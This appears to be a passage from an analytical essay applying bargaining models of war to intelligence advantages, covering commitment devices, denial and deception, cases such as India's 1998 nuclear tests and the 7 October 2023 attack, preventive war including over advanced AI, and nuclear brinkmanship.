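A commitment must last through the crisis, and the informed state must see that the rival cannot easily reverse it. Slow legal procedures and delegates with their own reasons to refuse come closest to meeting both conditions.

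Schelling described an envoy with fixed instructions who is too far away to receive new ones before time runs out. Modern governments can reach their envoys in seconds, and an informed state might read the new instructions as they arrive. A delegate who wants to refuse is more convincing. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more credibly than its customer can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that computer systems could become much better at showing others how they will decide. But a program would bind a government only if the government could not switch it off.

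Public opinion constrains a leader only if the public can see the concession. It does little to stop a leader from accepting a secret clause or a face-saving formula, and a better-informed state is well placed to propose either.

Automatic retaliation by the rival can deter an attack, but it does not by itself improve the rival's terms in a deal. If retaliation raised the informed state's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2, the rival would still prefer any offer above 0.2 to war, so the informed state would still offer about 0.2. The rival would get more only if it had also bound itself to refuse low offers. It could then hold out for as much as 0.49.

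Alliances have a similar limitation. Schelling suggested that a defence treaty between a strong state and a weak one is best seen as a way to give up an embarrassing freedom of choice. Stationing a small force that could not escape an attack makes the promise firmer. But a promise to defend the rival does not stop the rival from making concessions. A treaty that forbade the rival to settle without its allies' consent would stop it. If the rival had several allies, the informed state would have to persuade each of them to release it from that obligation.

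Domestic law can bind a government if changing it takes longer than the crisis. In Schelling's example, American negotiators are bound by limits that Congress has set, and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change them. A law that parliament can repeal overnight binds a government much less than a constitutional requirement for a referendum does.

The war in Ukraine shows how two such commitments can conflict. Ukraine's constitution allows changes to the country's territory only by national referendum. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 to forbid giving up territory, and in October 2022 it added four Ukrainian regions to the constitution's list of Russian territories. Each government can read the other's constitution and see why conceding would be difficult, but a settlement consistent with both constitutions would still require one side to abandon its claim.

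## Hiding and deceiving against a better-informed state

A rival that cannot make a binding commitment can still try to undermine the informed state's intelligence. It can use denial, which hides true signs, as a camouflage net does, or deception, which supplies false ones, as an inflatable tank does.

Denial restores the uncertainty that intelligence had removed. In the earlier example where the informed state was unsure only of the rival's cost of war, complete denial raises the rival's average payoff from 0.15 to 0.217 but also brings back a one-in-three chance of war. The rival would do better to hide everything except whether its cost is above or below 0.1, which gives it an average payoff of 0.233 without any war.

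A rival may feign strength to get a better deal or feign weakness to gain surprise in a war. Suppose war is worth 0.1 to the rival, and the informed state trusts the cables it intercepts. If a forged cable puts the rival's minimum acceptable offer at 0.25, the informed state offers 0.25 and there is no war. If the cable puts that minimum at 0.05, the informed state offers too little and the rival refuses. Feigning weakness therefore makes sense only if the rival expects to do better in a war for which its opponent has not prepared.

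### Feigning weakness

In the autumn of 1950, China hid the army it sent to stop American-led UN forces from taking over North Korea. Its soldiers took mountain roads and kept themselves and their equipment under cover by day. If an aircraft appeared, officers could shoot anyone who moved. In late November, American commanders thought the 440,000 UN troops faced at most 70,000 Chinese, but they faced more than 300,000. Schelling found China's secrecy puzzling, because a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the UN forces to halt.

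Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that a visible army would have been exposed to American air power and might have led Washington to put more effort into the war. A strong state wants to look strong while it bargains, but if bargaining fails, it wants its opponent to have thought it weak.

In Slantchev's model, the side with the secret makes the demand. Suppose the informed state knows everything about its rival except whether the rival is strong or weak, and thinks the two equally likely. War costs each side 0.05. A weak rival wins with probability 0.3. A strong rival wins with probability 0.7 if the informed state fights with its existing forces, but only 0.5 if the informed state mobilises more first, at a cost of 0.04. Mobilising is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is strong exceeds 20%.

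If strength were visible, a strong rival would get 0.59 and a weak one 0.35, without war. When strength is hidden, the model has an equilibrium in which weak rivals always demand 0.43. Strong rivals demand 0.59 75% of the time and otherwise pretend to be weak by demanding 0.43. The informed state refuses the larger demand 75% of the time, mobilising before it fights, and refuses the smaller one 25% of the time without mobilising. A strong rival that demands 0.43 is hoping for a refusal, because war against an unprepared opponent is worth 0.65 to it.

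War follows 44% of the time. Strong rivals get 0.485 on average, well below the 0.59 they would get if their strength were visible, while weak ones gain a little because strong ones hide among them. A strong rival in this model would therefore benefit from being spied on, provided the spying removed all doubt about its strength.

Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable. If surprise raised a strong rival's chance of winning to 0.75 instead of 0.7, the informed state would mobilise once it thought its rival was more than 16% likely to be strong. Strong rivals would then feign weakness 19% of the time instead of 25%, because they would have to demand less to avoid raising suspicion.

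### Hiding a battle plan

Sometimes a state can prove its strength without sacrificing anything. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate general let the Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, ride along the Confederate lines and count the guns. The commander decided his position was hopeless and surrendered. Lindsey points out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that such proof would end the wars in Slantchev's model, since a strong rival would rather have 0.59 than fight.

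Lindsey's own model concerns a secret that states keep even when proof is free and completely convincing. Both sides know how large the armies are, but only the rival knows which of its possible attacks would work best. Suppose it can attack along the coast or through a desert, and the informed state must decide which route to guard:

| Rival's chance of winning | State guards the coast | State guards the desert |
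|---|---|---|
| Weak rival, which attacks along the coast | 20% | 40% |
| Strong rival, which attacks through the desert | 80% | 40% |

One rival in ten is strong, and war costs each side 0.05. If a rival proves which type it is, the two sides settle and share the savings from peace equally, which gives a weak rival 0.2 and a strong one 0.4. (Lindsey also includes a middle type that does equally well by either route and tries to pick the unguarded one.)

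Strong rivals keep their secret and fight. Because most rivals are weak, the informed state guards the coast three times in four, which makes war worth 0.65 to a strong rival. Some weak rivals also fight, because their settlement is so poor that they lose nothing by betting that the informed state will guard the desert. War breaks out 30% of the time, and two-thirds of these wars are with weak rivals. The informed state could prevent these wars by offering every rival 0.325, but that would leave it with 0.67 on average, compared with 0.725 if it accepts the risk of war.

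In most bargaining models, a state that overestimates its opponent concedes more than it needs to, which keeps the peace. In Lindsey's model, it may instead defend the wrong place. Early in 1756, the French kept pretending to prepare an invasion of England after they had given up the idea. Britain kept a stronger fleet in the Channel than it needed and left its garrison on the Mediterranean island of Minorca short of men. The French took the island, and Britain declared war.

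The better-informed side can also be the one keeping a secret. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi commanders expected a direct assault on Kuwait and thought they could inflict more casualties than the United States would bear. American planners made a similar estimate, about 10,000 dead and wounded, so they planned to go around through the western desert. Lindsey argues that the Americans could easily have proved to Iraq that this was possible. The Iraqis could have tested the route by driving a few vehicles across the desert, and sporting goods shops sold the satellite navigation equipment that the Americans used. But Iraq would then have moved its troops to meet the attack.

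CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes China and Russia selectively disclosing advanced weapons to make other states revise their estimates of the military balance. The two models suggest that a state choosing what to disclose would keep secret the weapons that depend on surprise.

### Trusted sources as channels for false signs

If a rival discovers that the informed state is reading a particular cable, it can stop using the cable or use it to send misleading messages. A false report can achieve more when its source has a better past record. In the Second World War, German military intelligence ran the Serbian agent Duško Popov as a spy on Britain, but he was working for the British and gave the Germans false reports. They would have been more suspicious of a report from an ordinary diplomat.

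Suppose the informed state intercepts a cable saying that its rival will accept no less than 0.25. War is worth 0.6 to the informed state, as before. If the cable is genuine, a lower offer means war. If it is forged, the rival would accept 0.1. The informed state keeps 0.75 for certain if it offers 0.25. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when the cable is forged and gets 0.6 from war when the cable is genuine. It therefore offers 0.25 as long as it thinks the cable is at least as likely to be genuine as forged. Once it thinks forgery is more likely, it offers 0.1, and a rival that truly needed 0.25 goes to war. Successful deception by some rivals thus raises the risk of war for honest ones.

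Even a small suspicion that a spy is a double agent can reduce the value of spying. *Strategic Leaks in First-Price Auctions and Tacit Collusion* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2021) models two bidders, one of whom has a spy who reports the other's bid. If the item is worth 1 to each bidder half the time and nothing otherwise, the spying bidder expects to gain 0.5 and the other 0.25. With a 10% chance that the spy secretly works for the other side, the spying bidder expects 0.475 and its target 0.273. The auction differs from war in that both bidders gain at the expense of a seller, who has no counterpart in the bargaining model. But the effect of doubt should carry over, since a state that suspects some of its reports are planted can't take full advantage of the genuine ones.

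Additional sources make deception harder. Suppose a false army has an 80% chance of fooling any one kind of sensor. If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance of fooling all five of five kinds is 33%, and the chance of fooling all ten of ten is 11%. The rival has to fake radio traffic, heat and vehicle tracks as well as tanks, and keep them all consistent. However, if analysts interpret all ten sources through the same mistaken assumption, they can misread all ten at once. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* advises planners who can't hide from sensors to work on the enemy's biases, by learning what information the enemy needs and shaping the data that supply it.

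### India's nuclear tests of 1998

In late 1995, American satellites picked up signs that India was preparing a nuclear test at its Pokhran range. Declassified documents edited by Burr (2013) call the photographs "as clear as mud", but they were clear enough for the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, to protest, and India did not test. The New York Times later reported that the protest may have helped India hide its work by giving Indian officials an idea of what the satellites could see.

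For the next attempt, crews at Pokhran worked mostly at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place by morning. On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had carried out nuclear tests. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reported that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the analysts who handled Indian imagery was on alert when the first clear signs arrived. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the United States had cut back its analysis of the site. It adds that one analyst apparently noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the tests, but was waiting for someone to review his findings when the news broke.

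India had hidden its preparations but not its interest in testing. The governing party had campaigned on a promise to exercise the nuclear option. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee had also ordered tests during a brief earlier term, and the CIA must have known this, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, concluded that American officials had expected India's new leaders to behave as Americans would. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* also blames both analysts and policy officials.

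American agencies had also missed India's first test, in 1974, and the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* calls the official explanations of the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar". Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, credits Indian intelligence with the 1998 surprise. Both accounts can be right, because hidden test preparations are much harder to find when nobody sees a reason to look for them.

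The important difference for bargaining was timing. In 1995 Washington could object while India could still decide not to test, but in 1998 it could only impose sanctions afterwards. India's concealment prevented Washington from making an offer or a threat in time, though it did not win India a better offer. India's government was so publicly committed to the bomb that it might have tested anyway.

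### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Israel watched Gaza far more closely than the United States had watched Pokhran, and it had Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported that November that Israeli officials had obtained the plan, about 40 pages long, more than a year before the attack. The plan described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Israeli officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had just rehearsed a very similar attack, and a colonel dismissed her concern. On 7 October Hamas carried out much of the plan, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

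Hamas hid some things, including the date of the attack. Few of its leaders knew the date, and no document that Israel held in 2022 could have contained it. But Israel had the plan and had observed the training, and misjudged what they meant. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in 2025, found a long-standing assumption that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war.

Hamas encouraged that assumption. It stayed out of the fighting between Israel and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and it seemed to care about permits for Gazans to work in Israel. This resembles the small demand that a strong rival makes in Slantchev's model. The comparison is imperfect because Hamas may also have wanted the permits for their own sake, Hamas is not a state, and the two sides were not dividing an agreed prize.

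The Israeli response fits the model less well. In the model, a state mobilises on slight suspicion if surprise would be very damaging and precautions take few resources. Israel had Hamas's plan, and even a 5% chance that Hamas meant to carry it out would have justified more troops on the border. The officers seem to have treated an unlikely attack as one that would not happen. More sensors would probably not have helped, because the officers would have explained away their reports on the same assumption.

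### Whether AI favours hiders or finders

Many strategists expect AI to help the side searching for hidden forces. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, fears that widespread sensors and automated analysis will together expose even mobile missiles and submarines. Combining intelligence sources has already worked on a smaller scale. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a system that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It merged intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and ground reports, and cut the time it took to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

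Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues the opposite in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, sets out Geist's two main reasons. First, some data will be false, and an analyst needs a theory of which data to distrust. More data can't supply that theory, because they may be false too. Second, many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings, and the work of finding the right one can grow faster than any available computing power, so the answer may come too late, after the missiles have moved.

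Lin thinks the computational argument is weaker than it looks because it describes the worst case, which commanders may seldom face. They may also need only a good approximation, which is often much easier to compute. The hider also has a hard problem, since it must keep a false picture consistent across sensors it may not know about.

The argument about false data is more persuasive, especially because a hider knows its own forces. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), an article that preceded the book, proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate decoys, false signals and real movements to confuse an observer. A hider can test such a plan on an accurate model of its own army, while the finder must build its model from whatever the hider lets it see. A RAND report from January 2026, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has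 the Most Expendable*, adds that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) accordingly recommends that the American military use AI for deception.

AI analysis can itself be a target of deception. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the Chinese military trains its forces to mislead an opponent's AI as well as the opponent's soldiers.

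Which side gains probably depends on what is being hidden. Decoys can protect a few dozen missile launchers, because an attacker planning to disarm its opponent has to find nearly all of them. They are much less useful for hiding a large army massing on a border, like the Russian build-up that commercial satellites could see in 2021. A leader can hide a decision without decoys by keeping it to himself.

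Better deception would also make honesty harder to prove. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which even sincere openness might be mistaken for an elaborate fake. The ride at Munfordville worked because the Union commander believed what he saw. If he had suspected that the guns were dummies, the Confederates would have had to fight to prove the guns were real.

### What hiding restores to the weaker state

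Successful denial can restore both the rival's bargaining share and the risk of war, in proportions that depend on what it hides. In the earlier model where the rival's strength and resolve both varied, the informed state's best offers give these results:

| What the rival hides | Chance of war | Rival's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.156 |
| Resolve | 33% | 0.217 |
| Strength | 22% | 0.248 |
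| Both | 36% | 0.226 |

In this example, the rival does best to hide its strength and reveal its resolve. An informed state that is unsure only of its rival's strength makes generous offers, and it can still tell when a rival with a low cost of war is likely to refuse. Hiding resolve as well lowers the rival's payoff and raises the risk of war. If AI does favour hiders, it will mainly help them conceal forces, which is the concealment that benefits the rival most here.

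These gains depend on the informed state knowing that its information is incomplete. In the earlier example of a secret weapon, the rival got 0.3 in a peaceful settlement once the informed state had found the weapon. If the rival hides the weapon so well that nobody suspects it, the two states fight a war that is also worth 0.3 to the rival. The rival gains nothing from secrecy, and the informed state gets 0.45 instead of 0.7.

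Hiding a battle plan can benefit the rival much more, but only if it fights. The strong rival in Lindsey's model gets 0.4 from a settlement and 0.65 from a surprise attack. It cannot reveal the plan to demand 0.65 in negotiations, because the informed state would immediately move its troops to the desert.

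## Wars that full information does not prevent

If states could hide nothing from each other, wars caused by hidden forces or resolve would disappear, but wars caused by commitment problems would not. Powell points to long civil wars as a sign that hidden information cannot explain all fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years, the two sides usually know each other's strength, tactics and resolve quite well, yet they do not settle.

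Learning about an opponent can even make war more likely. In the 1930s Britain made repeated concessions, partly because it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East. By then, Powell argues, Britain was increasingly sure that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

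In the basic bargaining model, a state that knows its opponent's reservation point prefers conceding that much to fighting, however large the concession. When power is shifting, it may prefer to fight.

### A decline too large to compensate

Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The rival is the stronger side today and would win a war with probability 0.8, but by next year its chance will have fallen to 0.2. A war settles both years' prizes at once and costs each side 0.1. Both sides know all of this. The rival can expect:

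- from fighting now, 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5
- from peace, at most 1 this year and 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1 next year, or 1.1 in total

Next year the informed state will offer the rival only 0.1, because the rival could get no more by fighting then. The rival therefore does better by attacking now, even if the informed state gives up all of this year's prize. Both sides would prefer splitting each year's prize 80–20 in the rival's favour to fighting. Over the two years, the split would give the rival 1.6 and the informed state 0.4, while war is worth only 0.3 to the informed state. But next year the informed state could keep 0.9 instead of the promised 0.2, so the rival has no reason to believe the promise.

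Making war more costly does little to prevent it. If war cost the rival 0.2, fighting now would be worth 0.1 less to it, but so would next year's offer. The rival would choose peace only if war cost it at least 0.6.

The size of the fall in the rival's chance of winning matters much more. If that chance fell only to 0.65, the informed state could offer 0.95 this year and 0.55 next year, which together are worth as much to the rival as war. If it fell below 0.6, even all of this year's prize would be too small to make up the difference.

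More generally, Powell shows that bargaining must break down if the value of war to the rising side increases, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, it rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2. Powell also shows that the same condition explains preventive wars, first strikes and some wars over territory that would strengthen whoever held it.

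A similar problem can arise inside a government. Suppose the faction in power keeps 80% of whatever its country has and must give the rest to its opponents. It has a 50% chance of staying in power if it settles, but a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Its country has a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the prize. The faction would then insist on at least 83% of the prize in a settlement, while the other country would concede at most 76%. The opposing faction could prevent the war by promising the ruling faction a larger share if power changed hands, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in power.

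### Intelligence as a shift of power

Better intelligence can help a state both bargain and win a war. If its new satellites and AI analysis will be able to find a rival's mobile missiles, the rival's chance of winning will fall when these systems enter service. A rival that expects this has a reason to fight while it can still hide its missiles.

Losing a secret is not always a reason to fight, however. In the earlier example, the rival would win with probability 0.3 and its cost of war, *k*, is hidden. Suppose the informed state will learn *k* next year. A war now would settle both years' prizes and be worth 0.6 − *k* to the rival. If the rival keeps the peace, it will lose its information rent and get only 0.3 − *k* next year. The difference is 0.3 whatever *k* is, so the rival will accept 0.3 this year, and the informed state can offer that without risking war.

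Exact knowledge of a rival's reservation point makes it harder to compensate the rival for a military decline. Suppose the rival's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.55. If the two sides will share the savings from peace equally next year, the rival can expect up to 1 now and 0.55 later, a total of 1.55, which is better than the 1.5 it would get from war. If the informed state will instead know the rival's reservation point and offer no more than that, the rival can expect at most 1.45, so it attacks. Powell makes the related point that a state with more bargaining power has a larger cushion against adverse shifts. An opponent with superior intelligence can remove that cushion by offering the state only its reservation point.

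A rival weaker today than the ones in these examples is easier to satisfy from the current prize, unless its losses will last a long time. Suppose its chance of winning a war will fall only from 0.3 to 0.2, but there are ten annual prizes to divide and a war would settle them all. War now is worth 2.9 to the rival, while peace is worth at most 2.7 (the whole first prize plus 1.7 from the other nine).

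An informed state that is about to lose its access faces the same choice. Suppose it would win with probability 0.8 while it can read the rival's military orders, but only 0.5 after the rival changes its codes next year. War now is worth 1.5 to the informed state. If the rival will make next year's offer, peace is worth at most 1.4, so the informed state attacks. If the informed state will still make the offer, peace is worth up to 1.6, so it can wait. The rival is safer if it changes its codes without notice, because the informed state has no reason to attack early if it does not know its access is ending.

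Intelligence also affects whether states respond to real or imagined shifts in power. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) includes a model, built with Muhammet Bas, in which one state may be developing nuclear weapons and another sees its progress imperfectly. The watching state sometimes starts a preventive war by mistake and sometimes fails to notice the programme until it has succeeded. The outcome depends largely on when the programme happens to advance and when the other state finds out. A perfectly informed state would avoid the mistaken wars, but it would also know when a real programme was about to succeed, and might attack then.

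Hiding weapons from a better-informed state can become more expensive than war. Suppose the rival has to spend 0.03 a year moving its missiles to keep them safe. Over ten years this wastes 0.3, while a war that ended the contest would cost the two sides 0.2 in total. If neither side can make the spending unnecessary, no peaceful division is better than war for both. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Coe similarly explains the Iraq War by the costs of arming.

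### Finding forces and striking first

Locating a rival's forces may help the informed state only if it attacks before they move. Suppose the informed state would normally win with probability 0.7, but it has located the rival's missiles and would win with probability 0.95 by striking first. If the rival struck first, the informed state's chance would still be 0.7. If war costs each side 0.1 of what is in dispute, the informed state would attack rather than accept a share below 0.85, and the rival would attack rather than accept less than 0.2. These shares add up to 1.05, so no division can satisfy both sides.

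Both states would prefer a 90–10 split to a war in which the informed state struck first. But the rival would do better still by launching its missiles, so it could not be trusted to keep to the split. If the informed state's first strike succeeded only 85% of the time, that state would need at least 75% of what is in dispute, and any settlement that gave it between 75% and 80% would hold.

Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift of power. A state that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so the state's position weakens even if no treaty expires and no new weapon enters service.

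Intelligence that warns of an approaching attack makes a settlement easier to reach, as in the earlier example of surprise attack. The same satellites may also show where the other side's weapons are, which can tempt the informed state to attack. Whether the satellites make peace more secure depends partly on what weapons the informed state has. Knowing where a missile is parked creates little temptation to attack if the state has no weapon that can reach it before it moves.

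### Laboratory evidence

Historical wars usually involve both private information and shifts of power, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), the political scientist Kai Quek separated the two in laboratory bargaining games. Commitment problems sharply raised the rate of conflict. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference to that rate.

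This gives limited support to the idea that better information would not prevent such wars. A result that is not significant does not prove that there was no effect. The experimenter also explains the rules to laboratory players, whereas governments have to work out for themselves whether power is shifting and how fast, so the experiment leaves out some of the uncertainty that matters most in a real crisis.

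### Japan in 1941

From the autumn of 1940, American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher, which they called Purple. They were still reading it when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

Japan faced a rapid decline. After its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off its oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan's reserves would last two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. Congress had also voted in 1940 to expand the American navy by about 70%. Japan's fleet was about 70% as large as America's in late 1941, but Japanese planners expected that ratio to fall to around 30% by 1944. Baron Katō had warned of such a naval race in 1921, and it came after Japan abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s.

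The Americans knew that time was short. On 5 November Tokyo instructed its ambassador in Washington to have an agreement signed by the 25th. On 22 November it extended the deadline to the 29th, after which, it said, "things are automatically going to happen". American officials read both messages within a day or so. They also read Japan's last two proposals before its diplomats presented them.

Hull, the American secretary of state, considered a three-month truce in which Japan would withdraw from southern Indochina and receive some oil. He dropped the idea on 26 November, after China objected and reports arrived that Japanese troopships were heading south. Instead he gave the Japanese terms that included withdrawal from China and Indochina. Japanese aircraft carriers were already on their way to Hawaii, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

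A longer truce would have required promises that neither side could easily make believable. The United States could have cut off the oil again once its new ships were ready, and Japan could have used the oil to prepare its next conquest. Reading Tokyo's telegrams solved neither problem, nor did it slow the decline that made Japanese leaders unwilling to wait.

Both sides' information was far from complete, however. Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, and the Americans could read little of the Japanese navy's main code. Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Tōgō, later complained that American translations had made his messages sound more deceitful than they were. Japanese leaders misjudged American resolve, hoping that early defeats would persuade the United States to accept a compromise peace. A better understanding of that resolve might have deterred them.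 But they could prefer fighting in 1941 to fighting later even if they did not expect to win a long war, and knowing Japan's deadline did not give Washington a way to make waiting safe for Japan.

### Preventive war over advanced AI

Delaney applies the same reasoning to a race to build superintelligent AI. The first country to succeed might be able to outgrow all the others, invent decisive new weapons or disable their nuclear forces. Delaney thinks a country that developed such AI alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. Nobody could then punish it for breaking its earlier promises. The other countries might therefore attack before that happened, even though they would much prefer a guaranteed share of the new wealth to a war.

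In the bargaining model, a decisive advantage reduces the rival's later share to nothing, so the rival can get at most the first year's prize of 1 from peace. A rival with a 0.3 chance of winning today and a war cost of 0.1 would attack if it looked at least four years ahead. The cost of war matters more here than in the two-year example because the informed state cannot cut the rival's later share below zero. If war cost the rival 3, or three years' prizes, it would attack only if it looked at least fourteen years ahead. Nuclear weapons could raise the cost far above that.

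More transparency might not reduce this danger. Governments can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, but they have much more trouble telling what software it runs. Delaney thinks openness about AI capabilities would probably lower the risk of war on balance, but notes that a country could become more alarmed by what it learned. Delaney considers commitments a more important remedy, though a very difficult one. Reliable lie detection might show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, and a country might build an AI system that refuses to help it dominate others. Goldstein, writing about conflict between AI systems and humanity, proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, because increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. The same limit could help states that fear each other's AI.

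### Slow, uncertain and negotiable shifts

Many shifts of power are slow enough for the rising side to compensate its rival as they happen. As American power grew, Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere rather than fight to stop it. But a slow decline can still lead to war if it lasts long enough and the rival values the later years nearly as much as the first. Suppose the rival's chance of winning starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 a year. If there are three annual prizes to divide, war is worth 2.3 to the rival and peace can give it 2.4. If there are seven, war is worth 5.5 and peace at most 5.4.

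States may also be unsure whether a shift is coming at all. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that models without this uncertainty predict too much war. In the two-year example, suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that its probability of winning will fall to 0.2 and a 70% chance that it will stay at 0.8. Its expected probability is 0.62, which is just high enough for the informed state to prevent war with concessions. If a forecast that both sides trusted then showed that the fall was certain, the rival would attack, so superior forecasting could cause a war by removing the uncertainty.

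Proof that a rising state has good intentions would reassure a declining state, but proof of bad intentions could convince it to fight. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that is unsure of the rising state's goals limits its cooperation but does not start a preventive war, even when the shift of power is large. Preventive war is rational there only when the declining state knows that their goals are incompatible.

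The rising state can also agree to limit its growth in power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that if two states can freely negotiate over the sources of their power, even a large and rapid shift does not lead to war. In the two-year example, the informed state could give up enough weapons to leave the rival with a 0.6 chance of winning next year instead of 0.2. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux sees the Washington Naval Conference as a similar case, since it limited the fast-growing American fleet. India and Pakistan eased their fears of a surprise attack in 2002 by withdrawing troops from their border.

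An intelligence advantage is harder to trade away. Chadefaux acknowledges that states usually cannot give up knowledge or experience, but thinks this matters less than it seems, because they are useful mainly in combination with weapons. A state that has found its rival's missile sites cannot forget where they are, but it can scrap the missiles that would reach those sites in time. Giving up a capability is less practical when the technology behind it also supports the state's economy. Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours.

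Any such agreement also requires verification. The informed state can easily see whether its rival is complying, but here the informed state is the one making the concession, so the rival has to do the checking. The rival can count scrapped missiles with the help of inspectors or commercial satellites, but it would have much more trouble confirming that the informed state had stopped using an AI system to search for the rival's submarines.

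## Nuclear crises when one side knows the other's resolve

Between two states that could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, war would do each side more damage than the prize is worth, unlike in most of the earlier examples. Suppose the damage from a nuclear war would equal four times the value of the prize for the informed state and nine times for the rival. If the informed state would win with probability 0.7, war is worth −3.3 to it and −8.7 to the rival. Each would rather give up the whole prize than fight, so neither can credibly threaten a deliberate attack. Raising the informed state's chance of winning to 0.9 changes each value by only 0.2. Knowledge of the rival's forces therefore loses most of its bargaining value, unless it would let the informed state destroy them in a first strike.

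Nuclear powers still win and lose disputes. Schelling argued that this is because a leader who would never choose nuclear war can still make one more likely, for instance by putting forces on alert or letting warships confront each other. Both sides then face a growing risk of disaster until one gives way. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) describes this tactic, brinkmanship, as a "deliberate and controlled loss of control". The side that will accept more risk wins, so the most useful thing to know about a rival is how much risk it will accept.

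### When both sides know who is more resolved

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. At that level of risk, holding on is worth the same as giving way, so:

resolve = (value of prevailing − value of giving way) / (value of prevailing − value of disaster)

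Suppose prevailing is worth 1, giving way is worth 0, and a nuclear war leaves no prize to win, only losses of 4 for the informed state and 9 for its rival. The informed state's resolve is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the rival's is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

If both sides know these figures, there is no crisis. The informed state will push further than the rival, so the rival does better to give way at once than to risk disaster and give way later. Powell points out that both sides need only know whose resolve is greater, not the exact figures. Brinkmanship crises happen only when that is uncertain.

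### Choosing crises it can win

Suppose that only the informed state can compare the two sides' resolve. It can then challenge only the rivals it would outlast. A rival that understands this can infer from a challenge that the informed state expects to outlast it.

Suppose each state's resolve is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, and the rival's is 16%. A state that knew only its own resolve might challenge the rival whenever its resolve was above 10%. The rival would outlast such a challenger 60% of the time. But a state that also knows the rival's resolve, and picks only crises it can win, must have a resolve above 16%, so the rival would never outlast it. If the rival trusts this reasoning, it yields immediately and neither state runs any risk.

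But if rivals always yielded, the informed state would also challenge those it could not outlast. Suppose it knows that the rival's resolve is 10%, while the rival thinks the informed state's resolve is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. If the rival resists a challenge, the informed state can back down and lose 0.25 in standing, or press on. Pressing on carries an 8% chance of disaster; otherwise, the rival gives way. The informed state would press on if its resolve were 20% and back down if it were 5%.

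In equilibrium, the informed state always issues a challenge if it is the more resolved type, and does so 72% of the time if it is the less resolved type. The rival resists 80% of challenges. The chance of disaster is 3.2%, even though the informed state always knows which side would win. If it could prove its own resolve, the risk would fall to zero. A state with superior intelligence may therefore do more to prevent disaster by revealing its own resolve than by learning more about its rival.

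### A rival that doubts or raises the stakes

The rival may also think that the informed state has misjudged its resolve. In an example without bluffs, the rival's true resolve is 16%, but the informed state's agencies wrongly put it at 8% one time in ten. The informed state challenges the rival one time in five when the estimate is accurate and three times in five when it is mistaken. A quarter of the challenges the rival receives therefore come from mistakes.

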